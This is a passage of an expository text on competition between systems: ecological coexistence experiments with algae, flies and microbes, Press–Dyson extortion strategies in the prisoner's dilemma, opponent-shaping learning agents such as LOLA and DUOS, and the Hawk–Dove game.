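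Invasion tests can be wrong in both directions. Some species need a minimum number of individuals to grow, for instance because isolated animals fail to find mates, which biologists call an Allee effect. Such a species fails the invasion test even if it would persist once it was common. In the other direction, chance can end a coexistence that is stable in the equations. Badali and Zilman (2020) studied this risk at different degrees of niche overlap in *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion in a population*. If a jar can support 100 flies of either species, a density of 0.16 means about 16 flies, and a few bad weeks could kill them all.

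### Predictions from each species alone

Measuring the coefficients α usually requires letting the species compete, and by then the winner may already be obvious. The ecologist David Tilman proposed a way to predict the winner from measurements of each species grown alone. Algae in a tank use up phosphate as they grow, until the concentration is so low that their births just balance their deaths. Tilman called this concentration R\*. If one species has an R\* of 2 micrograms per litre and another has an R\* of 5, the first can grow at concentrations between 2 and 5, while the second shrinks. When a single resource limits every species, the one with the lowest R\* should therefore exclude the others.

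Ecologists have argued about how well the evidence supports this rule. *Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R\* Concept?* (2007) re-examined 13 experimental papers and found that 12 supported the rule, whereas an earlier review had counted eight for it and five against. Miller, Burns and colleagues, who wrote the earlier review, replied in *Evaluating support for the resource-ratio hypothesis* that few papers had tested Tilman's theory well, and that most of those studied algae and other freshwater producers in laboratories. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* reports that about 75% of all tests supported the theory, and that 23 of 25 studies of phytoplankton, the drifting algae of lakes and seas, supported it strongly. The rule therefore has a good record for algae in laboratories, where competition can depend on a single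 resource.

Two species competing for two resources may coexist if a different resource limits each species and each consumes more of the resource that limits it more. This consumption pattern makes each species limit its own growth more than its rival's. If each mainly consumed the resource that limited the other, the more common species would starve the rarer one, and the first to arrive would win.

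Zhang and Becks (2025), in *Mechanistic prediction of community composition across resource conditions and species richness*, tested this approach on 12 species of green algae. They grew each species alone for four days at 12 concentrations of nitrate, ammonium or phosphorus, and estimated how much of the nutrient it needed and how fast it consumed it. They used these estimates to predict the composition of 960 mixed communities of two to six species, which they then followed for 12 days. The predicted and observed shares of the species were 83.4% similar on average, compared with 53.5% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. The predictions did about as well at nutrient levels the researchers had not measured beforehand. Accuracy was lower for six species than for two, but still above 74%.

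Forecasting this way takes 12 sets of measurements for 12 species, while testing every possible community would take 4,095. However, not every losing species had time to disappear in 12 days, so the experiment tested forecasts of composition better than forecasts of survival. Based on the fitted figures, stable coexistence should be rare. Only 8 of the 66 possible pairs met both conditions for nitrate and phosphorus, both of which algae need. For nitrate and ammonium, either of which can supply nitrogen, 15 pairs did.

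### A forecast of extinction

Terry (2024), in *An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction*, tried to predict when a population would die out, using two fruit flies from the mountain rainforests of northern Queensland. *Drosophila pallidifrons* lives in the cooler highlands and *Drosophila pandora* in the warmer lowlands. Terry started each vial with five highland flies at 24 degrees, moved their offspring to fresh food every 12 days and raised the temperature by 0.4 degrees each generation. Half the vials also received small numbers of lowland flies in the second, fourth and eighth generations. In half of each group, the temperature also varied randomly by up to 1.5 degrees. Each of the four combinations had 60 vials. After ten generations, nearly all the highland populations had died out.

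Terry fitted a model of growth and competition to the counts and used it to calculate niche overlap and the fitness ratio at each temperature. In the model, highland flies exclude lowland flies when it is cool, the two coexist when it is warmer, and lowland flies exclude highland flies above about 26.7 degrees. For steady warming with competitors, the model predicted that the highland flies would go extinct after 8.04 generations, but they lasted 6.07 on average.

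At the temperature where the average population died out, the model gave more support to coexistence than at any other, so its error of two generations, or 0.8 degrees, is more serious than it may seem for such an abstract theory. Terry also built and tested the model with the same counts. When Terry refitted the highland flies' model without the data from the test vials, the forecast rose to 27.4 degrees, which the experiment reached only between its ninth and tenth generations. The forecast for vials with temperature swings was closer, at 6.57 generations against an observed 5.77.

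Terry compared these forecasts with direct simulations of the vials that used the same growth model but no coexistence theory. The simulations predicted extinction at 6.29 generations when lowland flies were present, very close to the observed average. But they predicted almost the same figure, 6.31, for vials without lowland flies, where the highland flies actually lasted 7.55 generations. The simulations therefore missed most of the effect of competition. Coexistence theory predicted the extinction date less accurately, but it correctly showed that competition and temperature swings together did less harm than the sum of their separate effects.

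Neither method could predict much about a particular vial. The middle two thirds of the populations in the main test died out between about the fourth and ninth generations. A vial that still had highland flies held about 20 females on average, so chance mattered a great deal. The forecast also depended on how Terry modelled that chance. With the same form of competition but a simpler statistical description of the random variation, the model predicted that the flies would pass through a stage of priority effects instead of coexistence.

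### Why pairs can mislead

Species that coexist in pairs may not coexist when all of them are present. Take three species in the Lotka–Volterra model, each with self-limitation of 1. Species 1 and 2 affect each other with coefficients of 0.4. Each affects species 3 with a coefficient of 0.8, and species 3 affects each of them with a coefficient of 0.4. All the coefficients between species are below 1, so every pair coexists. But species 1 and 2 together settle at densities of about 0.71 each. Their combined effect on species 3 is 0.8 × 1.43, or about 1.14, which is above 1, so species 3 cannot grow against both at once.

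Conversely, three species can coexist even when one species in every pair would exclude the other. Suppose they compete as in rock, paper, scissors, and the coefficients in each pair are 0.4 and 1.2, as in the second example above. All three can live together at densities of about 0.38 because, for each species, the third holds back the one that would otherwise exclude it.

If the larger coefficient is 1.8 instead, each of the three species still passes the invasion test. For example, when rock is absent, scissors eliminates paper, and rock can then invade scissors. But when all three are present, they take turns dominating, each turn lasts longer than the one before, and the rare species come ever closer to zero. In any real population, one of them would soon die out. Clark and colleagues therefore describe mutual invasibility as necessary but not sufficient for a community to be able to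 recover from every disturbance that doesn't wipe out a species. The test is especially unreliable when removing one species causes others to disappear.

Small laboratory communities have been more predictable than these examples. *Characterizing a stable five-species microbial community for use in experimental evolution* introduced each of five bacterial species into every combination of the others, and the newcomer could clearly invade in 71 of 75 cases. A follow-up, *Estimates of microbial community stability using relative invader growth rates are robust*, introduced several rare species at the same time. Most of the earlier results held, but *Stenotrophomonas* failed to invade ten times when introduced with other rare species, compared with once when introduced alone.

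### When whole communities mix

Microbes often meet as whole communities. When a leaf falls on soil, a river floods a field or two people kiss, hundreds of species that have lived together meet hundreds of others. Microbiologists call this community coalescence. Since no one could run invasion tests on every combination of species, they have looked for a property of the whole community that predicts which side will contribute more of the survivors.

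*Community-level cohesion without cooperation* (Tikhonov, 2016) uses a simple model in which species compete for food but don't feed or help each other. Each species can use certain food sources, and the amount of food an individual needs to maintain itself is roughly proportional to how many sources it can use. If T individuals use a source with supply R, each gets an equal share, H = R/T. A species grows when an individual's shares add up to more than it needs and shrinks when they add up to less.

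A small example shows how such species can still survive or die out together. Two sugars arrive at equal rates, and an organism needs an average intake of 1 for each sugar it uses. The first community has a specialist on sugar A that needs 0.90 and a specialist on sugar B that needs 1.03. Each multiplies until the share per individual just meets its need, so the shares fall to 0.90 and 1.03. The second community is a single generalist that uses both sugars and needs 1.94 in total, and it brings both shares down to 0.97.

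If the B specialist met the generalist alone, it would lose, because it needs a share of 1.03 and would get 0.97. When the two communities mix, however, the A specialist's feeding lowers the share of sugar A to 0.90, so the generalist needs a share of at least 1.04 of sugar B to cover its cost. The B specialist needs only 1.03, so it grows and the generalist starves, even though the generalist has a lower cost per sugar.

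Tikhonov proved that the changes in such a community always increase a single quantity, F. Once the community has settled, and with χ₀ as the average cost of using one source, F is:

F = (1/R_total) × Σ Rᵢ ln(χ₀/Hᵢ)

The sum, Σ, runs over all the food sources, and F is larger the further the community has driven down the shares. F extends Tilman's rule, by which the species that depletes a single resource furthest wins. In the example, F is about 0.038 for the two specialists and 0.030 for the generalist, which correctly predicts the result. Any set of species has only one highest value of F, so the model has no priority effects, and a mixture always reaches the same end whatever its starting proportions.

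Tikhonov simulated more than 100,000 communities of four species, with ten food sources, to test whether F or the efficiency of individual species better predicted the outcome. In one test, communities with a high F but individually inefficient members met communities with a low F and efficient members. Most of the species that died out came from the low-F communities. Across 10,000 random pairs, the mixed community resembled the parent with the higher F, while the average efficiency of the parents' members had almost no predictive value.

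This result holds only when species have nearly equal costs. In the main simulations, the costs per food source varied by about 0.1%, so a small change in the available food could change how the species ranked. When Tikhonov raised the variation to 10%, a community's F mostly reflected how efficient its members were, and the community effect faded. Tikhonov acknowledges that ecological dynamics can almost never be reduced to maximizing one quantity. In more realistic models, communities may still act as units, but no single score would measure their strength.

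Many microbes leak by-products that others consume. Lechón-Alonso, Clegg and colleagues (2021), in *The role of competition versus cooperation in microbial community coalescence*, added this leakage to a similar model. They measured competition by how many food sources the species shared and cooperation by how much of their leakage other species could use. When two communities mixed, the one with the lower score for competition minus cooperation usually contributed a larger proportion of its species to the merged community, because it had used up the food more thoroughly and left less for invaders. Communities that mixed repeatedly became less competitive, more cooperative, richer in species and harder to invade.

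The competition result agrees with Tikhonov, whose successful communities also divided up the food well. The cooperation result is less secure. Leaking food should make a species less efficient, but Lechón-Alonso and colleagues gave leaky species lower maintenance requirements, so that on average they could deplete food as far as the others. They acknowledge that cooperation's advantage depends on this choice. The pattern also reversed for pairs with very different levels of net competition when species leaked 90% of what they took in, the highest leakage tested. This reversal disappeared under another formula for maintenance requirements and was very weak when the model grouped species and foods into realistic classes.

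### Shared history and numbers

If communities succeed by dividing up their food, species that have evolved together should do better than species that haven't. Castledine, Buckling and Padfield (2018), in *A shared coevolutionary history does not alter the outcome of coalescence*, tested this with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In a still tube, it evolves into two main types, one living at the surface and the other in the liquid below. The researchers let 12 populations evolve separately for about 40 generations. They then made some communities from two types that had evolved together and others from types from different tubes, and let the two kinds of community compete in equal amounts.

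Both communities persisted in the mixture, and types that had evolved together did no better together than types from different populations. This is probably because the separate populations had evolved in parallel, so a surface type from one tube could replace a surface type from another. The strain did matter. Half of the populations carried a marker gene, and the marked liquid type did better alongside a marked surface type than alongside an unmarked one. This experiment is a weak test of Tikhonov's model, which would not predict a clear winner if all the communities used the food about equally well.

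Competitors that had evolved together coexisted much more reliably than those that had evolved alone. Barber, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability*, grew baker's yeast and a sourdough bacterium, *Lactobacillus plantarum*, for 925 generations, both together and apart. The original strains passed the invasion test, since every mixture moved to roughly equal numbers from starting ratios between 99 to 1 and 1 to 99. After the two species evolved together, both were still present in 95 of 96 cultures. Bacteria that had evolved alone reached much higher numbers on their own but did badly when grown with yeast again. Of three such strains, one survived in 8 of 28 cultures after 50 generations and another in 4, while the third declined without dying out.

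An invasion test therefore describes the species as they are when tested. It would have correctly predicted coexistence for the bacteria that stayed with yeast, but wrongly predicted it for two of the three strains that evolved alone. Measuring those strains' growth in isolation would not have revealed the error, because that growth had improved enormously.

Soil experiments suggest that the number of microbes on each side also matters, unlike in Tikhonov's model. For *Insights into the biotic factors driving the outcome of coalescence events* (2025), Huet, Romdhane and colleagues grew bacteria from a sandy soil in two broths that favour different groups. They varied the number of growth cycles to change the diversity, then diluted the resulting communities to three densities. They mixed each of the 12 communities with the original one, put the mixtures in sterilized soil and examined them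 after 45 days. The density of the added community explained 24.7% of the variation in the final composition, while its species composition explained 6.8% and its diversity 0.9%.

These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each property. The densities differed at least a hundredfold, but all the added communities had already lost at least 94% of the original diversity, so the experiment could show little about what a truly diverse rival would do. The added bacteria also came from the same soil as the original community. Mixing mostly changed how common the species were rather than which ones were present. It altered the share of about a third of the dominant types, more often lowering it than raising it. Forty-five days may also have been too short for the effect of the starting numbers to fade, as it eventually should under Tikhonov's model. On that timescale, at least,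 the number of microbes in each community was the most important measured factor.

Invaders can change a community even if they fail to establish themselves. Liu and Salles (2024), in *Drivers and consequences of microbial community coalescence*, describe soil experiments in which 99% of the invaders did not survive, yet the invaders still pushed an average of 69% of the regular resident species below the level of detection. The minority of residents that escaped then flourished.

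### What a population can lose

No fly or bacterium in these experiments was trying to exclude another species. A fly may look for food and places to lay eggs, and it can succeed at both while its population declines. The population has a target set only in the weak sense that it tends to return to certain numbers after a disturbance. In the Lotka–Volterra example, each species returns to a density of 1 when alone. A tank of algae returns to the winner's R\* much as the office returned to 19.4 degrees.

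Whether a community can lose by mixing with another depends on how its goal is defined. In Tikhonov's model, a mixture always ends with at least as high an F as the better of its two parents, because it still has all the species that produced that score. Neither community can lose if its goal is to use up its food as thoroughly as possible. But if the goal is the survival of its members, a community can lose everything, as the generalist did in the sugar example.

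The distinction between a held goal and a realised outcome still applies to a population that is rare but not extinct. Species 2 in the first example lives at a density of 0.16, but it would grow back to 1 if species 1 were removed. The invasion growth rate measures this kind of disposition directly, since it shows whether a population grows when it starts near zero.

An extinct population loses its disposition as well, unlike a losing pump, which keeps its set point. Once the last highland fly in one of Terry's vials has died, removing the lowland flies and cooling the vial to 24 degrees will not bring the highland population back. In the equations, a species with a density of zero stays at zero however favourable the other terms become.

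Whether such a loss is permanent depends on what lies outside the boundary the observer has drawn. Terry's vials were closed, so a population that died out by chance could not return. In the rainforest, flies from a neighbouring patch could recolonise the site and start the contest again. Microbiologists often cannot tell whether a population has gone. Some of the *Stenotrophomonas* that failed to invade had only fallen below the detection limit.

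## How one system can steer another's choices and learning

The heat pump that lost the contest over the office made more work for the winner, which had to keep offsetting its cooling. Other systems win by using the loser's efforts. A landlord who takes three quarters of a tenant's harvest wants the tenant to keep farming as hard as possible. The tenant still wants to feed a family, but most of the work towards that goal benefits the landlord.

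Removing the rival shows whether a system had defeated it or was using it. A system that has defeated its rival does at least as well without it, while a system that is using its rival does worse. Using a rival also requires the rival to keep its goal. For example, a tenant who stopped caring about the harvest would be no use to the landlord.

### An extortion strategy

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can impose an unequal division in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however the other plays. The payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the game goes on indefinitely. The extortioner needs to remember only the previous round. In one of their examples, it cooperates with the following probabilities:

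| Previous round | Payoffs to extortioner and partner | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change in its cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0, 5 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 5, 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the extortioner's chance of cooperating next minus its last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because no player's rate of cooperation can keep rising or falling forever.

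Now take what each player earned above 1, the payoff for mutual defection, and subtract three times the partner's surplus from the extortioner's. After mutual cooperation this gives 2 − 3 × 2 = −4. The other three rows give −13, 7 and 0. These are the numerators in the last column, so this quantity must average zero as well. In the long run, therefore:

extortioner's score − 1 = 3 × (partner's score − 1)

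The argument holds however the partner chooses, so the partner can't escape by using a longer memory or changing strategy rapidly. Press and Dyson called these zero-determinant strategies because they reached the result by making a determinant in the score equations equal zero.

A partner who always defects earns 1, and so does the extortioner. A partner who tosses a coin every round earns 1.52, while the extortioner earns 2.56. If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner defects in 4 rounds out of 11, and the partner earns 1.91 while the extortioner earns 3.73. No partner can earn more than 1.91, so always cooperating is the best reply. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, keeps the two scores equal in the long run, so both players earn 1, the only equal scores that satisfy the equation.

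The extortioner has to leave the partner some reason to cooperate. Press and Dyson call the 3 in the equation the extortion factor. As it increases, the extortioner's best score approaches 4.33 and the partner's falls towards 1, which the partner could get by defecting. With a factor of 5, the best scores are 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for the partner. Press and Dyson simulated a partner that made small changes to its strategy whenever they raised its own score. In all ten runs they plotted, and in many more, the partner ended up giving the extortioner its maximum score, though they did not prove that this always happens.

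Other zero-determinant strategies let a player set the partner's score to any value between 1 and 3, whatever the partner does. A player could switch between these strategies to reward a particular habit, and so train that habit into a partner that only tries to raise its own score. No zero-determinant strategy lets a player set its own score.

A partner that realises it is being extorted can refuse to cooperate. Defecting lowers its payoff by 0.91 a round but lowers the extortioner's by 2.73, so an extortioner that notices may offer better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusing achieves nothing if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and stopped watching.

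### Extortioners among their own kind

Extortioners do badly in an evolving population because they also have to play each other. If two of them use a factor of 3, each one's surplus over 1 must be three times the other's. That is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so they each earn 1.

In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) studied a strategy that holds every opponent to a score of 2. It scores 2.45 to 2 against Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. But two Pavlov players earn 3 each, while two players using the controlling strategy earn 2 each. Pavlov therefore has the higher average score in any mixture of the two, and in Adami and Hintze's equations it drove the controlling strategy to extinction from every starting proportion they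 tried. Simulations with 1,024 agents matched the equations.

Controllers do better if they can recognise and cooperate with each other. Adami and Hintze calculated that such controllers would outcompete unconditional defectors once they made up more than 20% of the population. They expected the advantage to be short-lived, since opponents could evolve to imitate whatever sign the controllers used to recognise each other.

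Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found zero-determinant strategies that succeed in populations by being generous. A generous player also ties the two scores together, but when they fall below the payoff for mutual cooperation, its own score falls further than its partner's. In a population of 100 under weak selection, selection does not favor any other strategy replacing a generous one if the partner's shortfall is at least 51% of the generous player's. In simulations where any strategy with a one-round memory could arise, populations spent more than 100 times as long near these robust generous strategies as chance would predict, except when the populations were very small.

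A generous player never outscores its partner, so it would come last in a tournament that counted victories. It succeeds by doing well against copies of itself. This advantage disappears if the two sides belong to separate populations, like a host and the microbes inside it, because extortionate hosts then never play each other. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion has much better prospects in this case, and suggests that host species could use it to "enslave" their microbes.

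### Learning that anticipates learning

Press and Dyson worked out their strategies by hand, but computer scientists have built agents that learn to steer others. In reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts the parameters of its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase its reward. A naive learner treats the other agent as a fixed part of the world. An agent that uses opponent shaping instead chooses actions for their effect on what the other agent will learn or do later.

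Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known method, LOLA. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two agents' parameters, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected rewards. A naive agent 1 changes its parameters by δ∇₁V₁, a step of size δ in the direction that most increases its reward if agent 2 stays the same. LOLA adds a term:

Δθ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

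The factor ∇₂V₁ is how much agent 1 would gain from each possible change in agent 2. The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how agent 1's parameters affect the direction in which agent 2 will learn, and η is the size of agent 2's learning step. The product of all three is how much agent 1 benefits from influencing agent 2's next learning step.

This can reverse a decision. Suppose each unit of cooperation lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3. Agent 2 cooperates at a level c, and agent 1 returns a fraction t of that cooperation, so V₁ = 3c − tc and V₂ = 3tc − c. Let c be 0.5, t be 0.2 and η be 0.1. Leaving out the common factor δ, the ordinary term for t is −0.5, so a naive agent 1 would return less. LOLA's extra term is (3 − 0.2) × 3 × 0.1 = 0.84. The total is +0.34, so agent 1 returns more. Once t passes one third, cooperating raises agent 2's payoff, so it learns to cooperate more.

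Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. A lone defector got 0 and its victim −3. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged −1.06 a round. Naive pairs did so 21% of the time and averaged −1.98. A separate experiment compared different pairings:

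| Pairing | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA and second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

A LOLA agent gets more reward than the naive learner it steers, but the naive learner also does much better than it would with another naive learner. A second-order agent, which assumes its opponent uses LOLA, gains nothing from looking further ahead. Foerster and colleagues cautiously took this as a sign that LOLA might not lead to an arms race, though they expected other methods could exploit LOLA.

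When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls their behaviour "arrogant", since each expects to shape the other without adapting in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces failures of LOLA to the same cause, with both agents pressing forward because each expects the other to give way.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) divides later methods into two families and extends the second to language models. The first family follows LOLA and calculates the opponent's next update. The second treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game and learns by trial and error how to play it. Advantage Alignment, a more recent method that works with more than two agents, is close to a formula for reciprocity. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains that the method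 makes an agent more likely to choose actions that help the others if its own past results were better than expected, and actions that hurt them if its results were worse.

### From extortion to cooperation

LOLA's success with copies of itself was puzzling, since one might expect a selfish agent that can steer a naive learner to extort it. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues offered an explanation in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024). They trained agents that see many successive games against the same opponent and adjust their policies only after the whole series. The naive opponents see one game at a time and learn after each batch of games. The training method credits an action with its effect on later games, including those it influences only by changing what the opponent learns. It doesn't need access to the opponent's parameters.

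Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, even when they started out always defecting. When Meulemans and colleagues made two trained extortioners play each other, both became cooperative, because each pressured the other to cooperate more. Agents also learned to cooperate in a mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents, because the naive learners gave them a reason to stop defecting and other extortioners gave them a reason to stop extorting. Without naive learners in the group, they stayed stuck in mutual defection.

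The same account explains when LOLA fails. A LOLA agent that looks only a few learning steps ahead models an opponent close to the real one, and pairs of such agents cooperate. An agent that looks many steps ahead models an opponent that has been learning naively for a long time and no longer resembles the LOLA agent it is playing. Two such agents try to extort each other, and both do badly. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed this by training a new naive learner against one of the policies produced with 20 steps of look-ahead, and the policy extorted the learner.

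Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, removed the separate class of naive learners. Their agents played half of their 100-round games against each other and half against simple opponents with random fixed strategies, and had to work out which kind of opponent they faced from its moves. They learned to identify an opponent and adjust to it quickly within a game, while training slowly changed their parameters from one game to the next. Across ten random seeds, they learned to cooperate with each other. Agents that received a label identifying the opponent ended up defecting, as did those that trained only against another learner.

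To find out why, Weis and colleagues first trained an agent only on the simple opponents, then froze its parameters. The frozen agent could still adapt within a game, and a new agent trained against it learned to exploit this by pushing it into unfair cooperation. When the researchers paired two agents that had learned this kind of extortion, each pushed the other towards cooperation, both within games and over the course of training. This last step was less reliable with A2C, a standard learning algorithm, because some pairs later fell back into defection. The networks were also small, with 128 hidden units, so it is still a conjecture that large language models will learn to cooperate in the same way.

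### Steering from observed moves alone

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used a system called DUOS to discover the learning rule automatically. DUOS trains a network to determine how an agent should change its policy after each match. In use, the network receives the moves and the agent's own rewards and payoff table, but never the opponent's policy, parameters or rewards. Lee and colleagues trained it to maximise the agent's reward over a whole series of matches against naive learners, copies of itself and other opponents, including some they had trained to exploit it.

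In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, DUOS and a naive learner each began by cooperating in about half the rounds. After 50 matches, the naive learner was cooperating 92.9% of the time and DUOS 16.4%. At those rates, the naive learner earns about 0.6 a round, less than the 1 it could guarantee itself by always defecting. It also does worse than any partner that plays its best reply to a Press–Dyson extortioner, since such a partner always earns more than 1.

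When Lee and colleagues replayed the series with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start, the naive learner cooperated only 14.1% of the time. The steering therefore depended on DUOS changing its policy as the learner changed, whereas the extortioner can keep a fixed strategy. When DUOS played a copy of itself, it cooperated in 93.4% of rounds overall and 99.8% by the end.

DUOS also had the highest average score in a prisoner's dilemma tournament, although it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. Winning a pairing by 2.10 to 1.30 earns less than mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, so counting wins would be a poor measure of how well DUOS reached its goal. Its ability to steer was limited in a more complex game about collecting coins, where the rule could only rescale ordinary learning steps and DUOS learned much like a naive learner.

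The naive learner pursues its own reward throughout, while DUOS shapes the learner's policy to earn rewards for DUOS. The learner's 92.9% cooperation rate therefore doesn't show that it has come to value cooperation. Pairing it with an unconditional defector would be a better test, because a learner that still pursues only its own reward should gradually go back to defecting.

### What predicts who steers

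One player may be able to steer another by committing to a strategy. If the other player will choose its best reply, the first can commit to the strategy that earns it the highest average payoff given that reply. This payoff is the Stackelberg value, which *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) uses to judge how well one player steers another. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) reports that a player can almost always obtain this value against a no-regret learner, which does about as well in the long run as the best single action would have done.

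Sometimes a player can get more by changing course while the learner is still relying on old experience. In the following game, the optimizer chooses a row and the learner a column, with the optimizer's payoff first:

| | Learner plays A | Learner plays B | Learner plays C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimizer plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, 0 | −2, −1 |
| Optimizer plays Bottom | 0, −1 | 2, 0 | −2, 1 |

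The optimizer aims to play Bottom while the learner plays B. If it committed to a fixed mixture, it could play Bottom at most half the time before C became better for the learner than B. At that point the optimizer would average 0, its Stackelberg value.

Suppose instead that the learner always picks the column that would have earned it the most so far. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds, and the learner plays A. The learner's totals for A, B and C are then 50, 0 and −500. The optimizer switches to Bottom, and about 50 rounds later A's total has fallen below B's, so the learner changes to B. C would now earn the learner more than B in every round, but C's total doesn't catch up until round 1,000. The optimizer earns 2 a round for the roughly 450 rounds in which the learner plays B, and averages about 0.9 a round over the whole game.

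A mean-based learner favours whatever has done best on average so far. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) notes that in some games the optimizer's extra gain against such a learner grows in proportion to the number of rounds. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) contrasts mean-based learners with no-swap-regret learners, which hold the optimizer to roughly the Stackelberg value. A no-swap-regret learner could not have done much better by replacing every use of one action with another. The learner in the example does not have this property, because it should have played C in most of the rounds when it played B.

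An optimizer benefits from knowing which learning rule the other system uses. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies an optimizer that uses advice about the learner's algorithm to work out a strategy. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* shows that an optimizer that doesn't know the learner's payoffs can take exponentially longer to find the best commitment if the learner is mean-based. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* shows that calculating the best course of play can be computationally hard even against a fully known learner.

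Speed is a less reliable guide to which system will steer the other, though there is a good argument that a slow learner should exploit a fast one. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) shows that if one player learns much more slowly than the other, the slow player becomes the leader. The fast player adjusts as if the slow one were standing still, so the slow player learns against an opponent that has already adjusted. Biologists call a similar idea the Red King effect, in which the slower-evolving partner in a mutually beneficial relationship gets the larger share of the benefits. *The extended phenotypes of marine symbioses* applies it to corals, which may "enslave" the faster-evolving algae inside them by repeatedly favouring the more generous ones.

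But the learner in the example lost because it was too slow. One that considered only the last few rounds would have switched to C almost immediately. In the coin-matching game from the first section, a player that is slow to stop favouring heads will also lose to one that notices quickly. Biology has an opposite prediction, the Red Queen effect, in which the faster-evolving species gets the larger share. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, found that either effect can occur in their model. Adding rewards, making the payoffs unequal or changing the number of partners on each side could switch the model from one effect to the other. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) treats speed as something a player can choose for strategic reasons, so a difference in speed may result from the contest as much as it affects the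 outcome.

The experiments with learning agents don't isolate the effect of speed either. Meulemans and colleagues' extortioners adjusted their parameters less often than the naive learners, but they also saw more games and valued later ones. Weis and colleagues' new agent extorted a fast learner whose parameters were frozen, so the fast learner could not learn from one game to the next that it was being exploited. DUOS and its naive opponent both updated once after every match, yet DUOS exploited the opponent.

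Foresight explains these results better. In all three experiments, the steering agent had trained to maximise rewards over a period long enough for the other agent to adapt, while the other agent ignored its own effect on the steering agent's future behaviour. DUOS steered the naive learner even though the naive learner could read DUOS's policy exactly and DUOS could see only the naive learner's moves. However, DUOS did have some knowledge of the learning rule, because it had trained against naive learners.

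How much a steered system can lose also depends on the game. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) points out that a follower in the prisoner's dilemma can always secure the payoff for mutual defection, but that in some other games its best replies to an optimal leader leave it arbitrarily worse off than a single round would. A safe option also does not protect a system whose learning rule leads it away from that option, as happened with the naive learner that faced DUOS.

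When both sides have foresight, it no longer predicts which one will win. Extortioners that keep learning may teach each other to cooperate, but agents that have learned to expect submission can also harm each other. Lee and colleagues saw this in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight scores 4 if the other swerves and 0 if neither does. Two earlier shaping methods, which had trained only against naive learners, kept going straight. DUOS, using the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma, would not give way to them, and most of their rounds ended in a crash.

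## When each system stops the other from reaching its goal

In the game of Chicken, two drivers who crash both do worse than either would alone on the road. Two systems can also disrupt each other without fighting, by chasing each other endlessly or by using up a resource they both need.

### Fights over a prize

Biologists study fights between animals using Hawk–Dove, a game much like Chicken that comes from a 1973 paper by John Maynard Smith and George Price. Two animals meet over food worth 4. Hawks fight until one is injured, and the injured hawk loses 10. Doves share with each other and give way to hawks. Two hawks are equally likely to win, so each has an expected payoff of (4 − 10)/2, or −3.

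| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A hawk | −3 | 4 |
| A dove | 0 | 2 |

If a proportion x of the animals are hawks and they meet at random, hawks average 4 − 7x and doves average 2 − 2x. Hawks therefore do better than doves when they are rare and worse when they are common. The replicator equation, a standard model of selection, makes each type's share of the population grow at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average. For hawks this gives:

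dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 5x)

The hawks' share rises when it is below 40% and falls when it is above, so any mixture of the two types settles at 40% hawks. Both types then average 1.2, although every animal would get 2 if they were all doves. An all-dove population doesn't last because the first hawk to appear in it gets 4.

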